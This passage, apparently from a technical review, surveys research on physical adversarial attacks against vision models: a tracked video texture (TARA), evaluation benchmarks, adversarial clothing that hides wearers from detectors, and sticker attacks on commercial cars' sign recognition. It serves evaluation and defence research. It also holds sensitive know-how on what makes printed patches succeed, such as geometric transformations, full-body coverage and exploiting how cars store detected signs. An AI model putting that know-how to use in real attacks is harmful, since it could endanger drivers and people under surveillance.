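They built their test from 605 clips of EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, and 328 clips of Something-Something V2, in which people handle everyday objects. They prepared each clip in six steps:

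1. A person marks a flat area on an object in one frame, called the reference frame, where somebody could attach a print.
2. Software places a grid of points in this area and follows them through the clip with TAPNext++, a point-tracking model.
3. For each frame, the software estimates the homography that takes the points from their reference positions to their new ones.
4. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, boxes the surface and anything in front of it, such as a hand. SAM 2, a version of Segment Anything that also handles video, turns the boxes into masks.
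5. The software takes the area where the texture should appear and removes whatever lies off the surface, outside the picture or behind the hand. The rest is the visibility mask for that frame.
6. A person checks the result for drift, sudden changes of size and mistakes about what is hidden, and corrects it where necessary.

Some tracked points will be wrong, as when one jumps from the mug to a passing finger. The software therefore fits homographies to many small random samples of points and keeps the one that agrees with the most points. It rejects that homography if too few points agree with it, or if those that do all lie in the same part of the area. When tracking fails, another model matches the frame to a nearby frame that has already passed the checks.

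Each homography connects its frame directly to the reference frame. If the software linked each frame only to the one before, an error of half a pixel per step could add up to about 15 pixels over 32 frames.

A second mapping places the texture in the reference frame, and combining the two gives the texture's position in a later frame. For a simplified example in one dimension, suppose the mapping to the reference frame doubles positions on the texture and adds 20. A point at position 10 then lands at pixel 40. If the surface looks half as large in a later frame, and the mapping to that frame halves pixel positions and then adds 100, the point moves to 0.5 × 40 + 100, or pixel 120. A real homography also includes rotation and perspective.

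The software can now insert the texture δ into each frame x:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·W(δ)

W warps the texture with that frame's homography, and M is that frame's visibility mask. This is the formula for an opaque sticker, except that W and M change from frame to frame while δ stays the same. If a hand hides part of the texture in one frame, that part can still contribute to the optimisation in a later frame, when the hand has moved away.

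The software found a usable position for the texture in 74% of the sampled kitchen frames and 90% of the others. It left the remaining frames unaltered. In some of them the texture was out of view, but in others the software failed to find a surface that a camera would have seen, so the tests on video files may slightly understate how well the attack works.

### The new loss

When one texture has to work across many videos, the gradients from different videos often conflict. Brightening a spot on the texture may make the model's prediction worse in one clip and better in another, so the gradients partly cancel. TARA therefore optimises the texture in two stages.

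The first stage works on the model's internal representation of a clip, a list of numbers from which it makes its prediction. Write cᵢ for the representation of clip i without the texture and aᵢ for its representation with it. The loss, averaged over pairs of clips i and j, is

log(1 + exp([s(aᵢ, cᵢ) − s(aᵢ, aⱼ)] ÷ τ))

where s measures similarity and τ is a constant, here 0.1. Suppose an altered clip has a similarity of 0.9 to its own clean version and 0.3 to another altered clip. The loss is then about 6. If the two similarities were reversed, it would be about 0.002. Minimising it draws all the altered clips towards one region, away from their clean versions, so that a change to the texture that helps in one clip is more likely to help in the others.

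The second stage lowers the probability the model gives the correct answer. It gives more weight to clips that show less of the texture, so that close-up views don't dominate. A clip with a quarter of the typical visible area counts twice as much as a typical one.

### What the texture achieved

The main test was action anticipation, in which a model watches part of a kitchen video and predicts the next action. Xia and colleagues attacked three models: V-JEPA2-L from 2025, V-JEPA2.1-B from 2026 and the older AVT-B. These are white-box results, averaged over the three models, on clips that the optimisation had not used:

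| Texture | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| TARA, complete | 41.1% |
| TARA without the second stage | 39.2% |
| TARA without the first stage | 36.4% |
| EOT with the same tracked surfaces | 35.7% |
| TARA optimised at the image centre, without tracking | 6.6% |
| Random texture | 5.4% |
| Plain black texture | 4.4% |

Covering part of the object explains little of the effect, since a black texture of the same size caused an error in only 4.4% of cases. TARA's lead over EOT comes mostly from one model, V-JEPA2.1-B, where TARA's rate was 67.1% and EOT's was 57.1%. For AVT-B, the rates were 30% and 25%, a difference of three clips out of 60. For V-JEPA2-L, they were 26.1% and 25.1%, and repeating TARA with different random starts changed its rate by more than this difference.

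Xia and colleagues then printed the textures, attached them to flat surfaces and filmed people performing actions. Against V-JEPA2-L, the only model in this test, the printed TARA texture succeeded 32.1% of the time on anticipation and 28.2% on recognising the action in the clip. The printed EOT texture reached 28.6% and 23.1%.

When software inserted the TARA texture into the recorded scenes, the rates were 32.4% and 25.8%, so printing seems to have barely weakened this attack, though it had removed most of the effect of Biton and colleagues' patches. But the printed tests compare two separate performances of an action, one with the texture and one with a plain white patch in the same place. A model might label two performances differently even with the same patch on the object, and Xia and colleagues don't report how often the labels differed between two recordings with white patches.

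In simulated tests, blur weakened the texture most, particularly for anticipation, while brightness, noise and JPEG compression made little difference. Blur matters more in video than in still images because the object's motion adds to the blur from the lens.

### Tracking or the loss?

TARA succeeds mostly because its optimisation accounts for how the texture moves. Without this, the success rate fell from 41.1% to 6.6%, hardly better than a random texture, even with both stages of the new loss. Plain EOT with tracked surfaces came within about 5 points of the full method.

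This comparison may exaggerate the value of accurate tracking. The untracked texture stayed at the centre of the image throughout the optimisation. EOT's usual random changes of position and size need no tracking and might have recovered much of the loss, but Xia and colleagues gave every competing method the tracked surfaces. They also did not test the homographies without the visibility masks, so the masks' separate contribution is unknown.

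The new loss helped more in harder tests. On 74 clips from 35 recordings, where both the video and the movement of the surface were new, TARA succeeded 28.8% of the time against V-JEPA2-L, compared with 16.2% for EOT. Against DiLA, a model that generates future video frames, TARA raised the average squared error to 2.8 times its normal level, while EOT raised it to 1.2 times.

The choice of loss also matters more than the narrow gap between TARA and EOT suggests. Four other published attacks, adapted to use the same tracked surfaces, had average success rates of only 15% to 24% on anticipation. A high success rate required tracking in these tests, but a poorly suited loss could still remove more than half of the benefit.

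## Field measurements: where physical attacks work and where they fail

If a detector misses a person who is holding an adversarial patch, the patch may have worked, or the person may have been too far away to detect. Researchers can tell which only by photographing the same scene without the patch. Many published success rates lack this comparison, so they can make an attack look stronger than it is.

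### What a sound test needs

The simplest correction is attack gain, a measure that *AdvScene* uses:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

Both rates have to be measured at the same distances and angles and in the same light. Cheng and colleagues' printed patch, for example, had a gain of 36 points at 45 m (65% minus 29%) but only 2 points at 50 m (100% minus 98%).

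The attack success rate addresses the same problem but requires a clean photograph to match each patched one, as in Eykholt and colleagues' road-sign tests. Attack gain needs only enough photographs of both kinds taken under the same conditions. It is not very informative where the model rarely recognizes the object even without a patch. At 50 m, for example, no patch could have gained more than 2 points.

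Bagley and colleagues also tested a black screen and a screen of random noise in front of their cardboard figures, to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the object. The detector's scores tended to fall with distance in these tests too, and this fall would have looked like part of the attack without the controls.

The patch also has to stay the same throughout the test. If researchers optimise a new pattern for each camera position, every pattern may succeed from its own position even though no single printed patch would work from all of them.

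Finally, researchers need to report the distances and angles they photographed from, because these affect the average success rate. Suppose a patch works in 90% of photographs taken from 2 m and 10% of those taken from 10 m. The average is 74% if researchers take 40 photographs at the nearer distance and 10 at the farther one, but 26% if they swap those numbers.

### Photographs by volunteers

In most early physical tests, the researchers chose the viewing conditions. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) left that choice to 20 volunteers, who photographed 60 printed patches with their phones in public places. The volunteers varied the distance, angle and setting, and took 1,011 photographs.

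The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Braunegg and colleagues computed 20 of them for each of three detectors, using EOT. They first pasted the patches into image files, then ran the detectors on the volunteers' photographs. These are the shares of pictures in which each detector reported an object at the position of a patch computed for it:

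| Detector | Chosen object, image files | Chosen object, photographs | Any object, image files | Any object, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Much of the fall is due to patch size. The digitally pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones generally filled about 2% of the photograph, which was also below the range used in optimisation. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the picture, the detectors reported the chosen object in 3% to 7% of the digital images and 1% to 15% of the photographs. For Faster R-CNN, the printed patches in this group did better than the pasted ones. The rates at which the detectors reported any object still fell, from 53–80% in the digital images to 14–41% in the photographs.

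The rates for any object are hard to interpret because every photograph contains an adversarial patch. Braunegg and colleagues noticed that the detectors often labelled round patches as frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as kites or books. Plain coloured cards might have produced some of the same detections, and photographs of such cards in the same places would have shown how many.

Only 1.5% of the volunteers' photographs show a patch from more than 45° to the side. Just nine of these steep photographs are of Faster R-CNN's own patches. The detector reported some object in seven of the nine (78%), compared with 42% of the photographs of its patches taken from the front, but it reported the chosen object in none of the nine.

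Patches that still work when photographed are usually bright and bold, which might make them easy for a defender to find. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector on ordinary pictures with patches pasted in, and it located 98% of the printed patches in the test photographs. A version trained on patches of random noise did equally well, so the detector had probably learned to spot bright, busy shapes rather than anything specific to adversarial patterns. For *Segment and Complete* (2021), a defence that segments and removes patches, annotators later marked the exact pixels of each patch in the APRICOT photographs.

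*REAP* (2022) covers many more scenes, but with digital patches instead of printed ones. It uses 14,651 images of road signs from a collection of street photographs. Software draws a patch onto each sign, matching its position, angle and lighting. The signs vary in size and distance, and some are partly hidden. Existing attacks failed on most of the images. Success rates on a synthetic version of the benchmark were also poor predictors of success rates on the realistic one, so results for the many attacks that researchers have tested only on simple simulations may be unreliable.

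### Mapping where one patch works

APRICOT and REAP mostly show each scene from a single position, so they can't show how a patch's effect changes as a camera moves around it. Yuan and Zhang developed *AdvScene* in May 2026 to measure this. They call the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed, deployed patch still works its operational envelope:

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one set of conditions, such as a camera 2 m away and 30° to the side, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds there and 0 if it fails. The envelope for a sticker on a mug might extend from 0.5 m to 2 m and up to 30° to either side.

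Photographing a patch from thousands of positions would take too long, so Yuan and Zhang render most of the views. They photograph the clean scene from many positions and build a 3D Gaussian splatting model of it. They then use an existing attack to compute a patch for one view, called the anchor view, and add the patch to the model by recolouring Gaussians on the object's surface and adding new ones for fine detail.

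Only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. A blob floating in front of the object could match that view but look wrong from every other angle. Yuan and Zhang therefore keep the new blobs close to the object's surface and penalise changes to the rest of the scene in other views.

To check the renders against reality, the researchers printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph of a printed patch, they rendered the model from the same camera position. They also tried the usual flat overlay, distorted to match each view.

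The patches were meant to make a Vision Transformer give a chosen label, in a white-box setting. These success rates are shares of all the images, not only those that the classifier labelled correctly without the patch:

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene render | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
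| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The flat overlay overestimated the overall success rate by only 6.5 points, but it predicted far too much success in some conditions and too little in others. Its worst error was at distances under 1 m and angles over 45°, where it predicted 59.85% success and the real patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can still look as if it faces the camera when a real patch would be seen from the side.

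A steep angle can't be the whole reason for that failure, because the real patches had their highest success rate, 66.89%, at angles over 45° and distances of 1 to 3 m. The renders had a similar rate, so an accident of printing or lighting is unlikely to explain it. The two groups may contain different objects, some easier to attack than others, but the published rates combine all seven objects, so they can't be used to check this.

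The renders were too optimistic beyond 3 m, by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. The overall figures, 45.96% and 45.26%, are close partly because errors cancel out. Averaged over the eight groups, the renders were off by 6.3 points and the flat overlay by 19.0.

### What widens the envelope

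Yuan and Zhang then rendered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, each with 2,457 camera settings. Attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view and less often as the camera moved away from it or turned. Rolling the camera mattered less, since that only rotates the picture. Larger patches worked better but failed under the same conditions as small ones, and round patches worked under much the same conditions as square ones.

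In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so the sign looks steeper when the camera moves one way from the anchor view and flatter when it moves the other way. The envelopes also differed between the two detectors on the same views. These scenes are the most relevant to road safety, but many of the signs were probably more than 3 m away, where the renders had been least reliable when checked against photographs.

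The scenes also allowed a separate comparison of each usual component of a physical attack. Without EOT, a patch almost never worked away from the anchor view. Mild simulated changes helped slightly, strong ones greatly widened the range of conditions in which the patch worked, and very strong ones brought no consistent further improvement.

The benefit came mostly from simulating changes in geometry, such as rotation, scale and perspective. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for camera resolution and rounding, had close to zero effect in most conditions. Combining all the changes made the patches somewhat more reliable over distance than geometry alone did. Penalising total variation helped a little in some cases, and the non-printability score made hardly any difference.

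Yuan and Zhang ran this comparison on rendered scenes, which made it an unfair test of the non-printability score. No printer altered the colours, so penalising unprintable ones could not help. The renders also left out motion blur and changing light. The results are good evidence that an attack needs geometric variation, but weaker evidence that it does not need the other terms.

Yuan and Zhang optimised a patch for an object in one scene, such as a book, and moved it to an object of the same kind in another scene. Its success rate fell almost to the rate at which the clean object received the target label. The experiments that pasted clean objects onto new backgrounds had only suggested that a change of scene could defeat a working perturbation. In this test a working patch did fail in a new scene, but the object was also different, so the change of background may not explain the whole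 drop.

### Clothes that work from almost every side

A printed pattern can do far better than these patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers from cloth printed with a pattern and filmed two people wearing them. An undefended Faster R-CNN missed the wearers in 99.22% of the test images, averaged over distance, when they walked towards the camera or away from it, and in 96.09% when they turned in circles 4 m away.

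Zhang and colleagues report no failure rates for the same people in ordinary clothes, so we don't know how much the attack raised these rates. The increase is probably large, because in rendered images the detector's average precision was 88.5 out of 100 with randomly patterned clothes and 0.2 with the adversarial pattern. The test also counted a wearer as missed unless a confident "person" box overlapped the true outline box by more than half, so a box around the head alone would have counted as a miss.

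The patches in AdvScene succeeded less than half the time, and several differences between the two attacks could explain the gap. Yuan and Zhang's patches covered about a fifth of the object, whereas the clothes surround the wearer, so part of the pattern is visible from every direction. Zhang and colleagues also optimised the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person, rendered from different angles in front of several hundred backgrounds, instead of starting from one view. They shifted the pattern slightly at each step because clothes don't sit in the same place on different bodies.

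The clothing attack was also easier, because it succeeded whenever the detector missed the person, while a patch in AdvScene had to produce one particular label. The two attacks targeted different models, and Faster R-CNN dates from 2015. Both attacks were white-box, so knowledge of the model doesn't explain the gap.

Nobody has tested these differences separately, but coverage seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues added defences to the detector, most worked best when the wearer was side-on to the camera, where the least fabric is visible.

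The clothes beat all nine defences tested, with success rates of at least 64.84%. Clothes optimised only on the undefended detector still beat six of the defences more than 70% of the time, but were much less successful against the other three. They beat adversarial training, the most effective defence against them, only 5.47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised that rate to 64.84% by including the adversarially trained detector in the optimisation.

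*Segment and Complete* did not change the attack's success rate, which was 96.09% with and without it. The rates also matched for three other sets of clothes. Presumably the defence never detected a whole outfit as a patch to remove. The high detection rate on the APRICOT photographs therefore may not carry over to patterns that look less like a coloured card.

Digital tests can mislead defenders as well as attackers. Jedi, a defence that looks for unusually complex regions, performed best against this pattern in rendered images. With the real clothes it ranked fifth, and the attack succeeded 87.50% of the time.

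### Tests on commercial cars

All of these studies test a classifier or detector on its own. A car has its own camera and undisclosed models, and its software decides when to show the driver a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. The attack required no access to the model and worked consistently in real driving conditions.

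A successful attack on one car doesn't show how common the weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two recognised stop signs, and three recognised 25 mph (40 km/h) speed limit signs.

Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide signs: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the attack of Zhao and colleagues, and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars.

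The researchers drove towards each sign at 8 km/h across an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 m away. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Three attacks, two research detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times.

The cars displayed the clean signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every attacked speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

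An attack's success on research models is a poor guide to its success on a particular car. The overall success rate in these tests was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried the attacks on unfamiliar models. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had the highest original rate, 89.8%, and had worked on one unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. One of the two successes came from the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest original rate, 18.9%.

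Three runs are too few to show that a car is safe, because an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four, so it assumes that a brand's other models behave the same way.

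### What happens when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory had made many of the attacks fail. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there and cleared the reading only after passing that spot.

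An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed during the entire approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. The opposite holds for an attack that makes the car report a false sign, which needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are an attack's success rates in these stretches, then

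success in hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

success in creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, it hides a sign from the car in all five 3.1% of the time but creates a false sign in at least one 96.9% of the time.

They applied the first formula to white-box attacks on research detectors, using stop signs that they had printed and measured outdoors. The last column is the estimated success rate against a car with such a memory:

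| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5% |

The first and third attacks have similar averages but fail at different distances, and the car may detect and store the sign at the distances where either attack fails. If the detectors also missed some clean signs at 25 to 30 m, the high rates there overstate how well the attacks work.

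The estimates depend on how quickly a car stores a sign. Wang and colleagues could not measure this time exactly and knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. For the attack of Eykholt and colleagues and a car travelling at 48 km/h, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs a full second to store the sign and about 2% if it needs half a second.

The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but neighbouring stretches, like neighbouring video frames, have much in common, so the true success rates may be higher than the estimates.

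Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the four cars either. The car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop sign, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. But even for the car without memory, an attack counted as failed if the car displayed the sign once before reaching it. Driving slowly also made the sign harder to hide, because the car had more time to get a clear view of it. The approach from 50 m lasts more than 20 seconds at 8 km/h but less than four at 48 km/h.

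A car that stores the signs it detects is more vulnerable to false ones. Against research models they were not designed for, Zhao and colleagues' attacks had an estimated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs, so their low success rate can't be applied to false ones. These tests also measured only what the car displayed, not whether it braked or whether a driver relying on the display would have missed the real sign.

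### Whether changing conditions protect a system

Attacks on commercial cars mostly failed, probably mainly because the attackers did not know the models the cars use and because of the way the cars store signs. Changing weather and light did not cause the failures. Wang and colleagues drove only on sunny afternoons, kept the light level within a narrow range and had the car park to themselves, yet 28 of 30 combinations still failed. An attacker who knew more about a particular car would be at less of a disadvantage, whatever the weather.

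Variation limits many patches. When Bagley and colleagues switched from cardboard figures to real people, their patches failed in most tests where the person turned or moved sideways. Their physical results on unfamiliar detectors were too weak to report. But they had optimised a patch for one part of the body, and the clothes show that a pattern covering the whole body can keep working as the wearer turns.

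A low average success rate can also obscure a real risk on a busy road. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign affects one car in a hundred, and those cars miss the sign on a fifth of their approaches. If 5,000 cars pass each day, about ten of them will miss the sign.

The protection that variation provides depends on who controls the viewing conditions. A patch that works only from 1 to 3 m is of little use against a car that has to read a sign from much farther away. The same patch may work against a camera above a door, because everyone who enters passes within that range, at nearly the same angle and under the same lamp.
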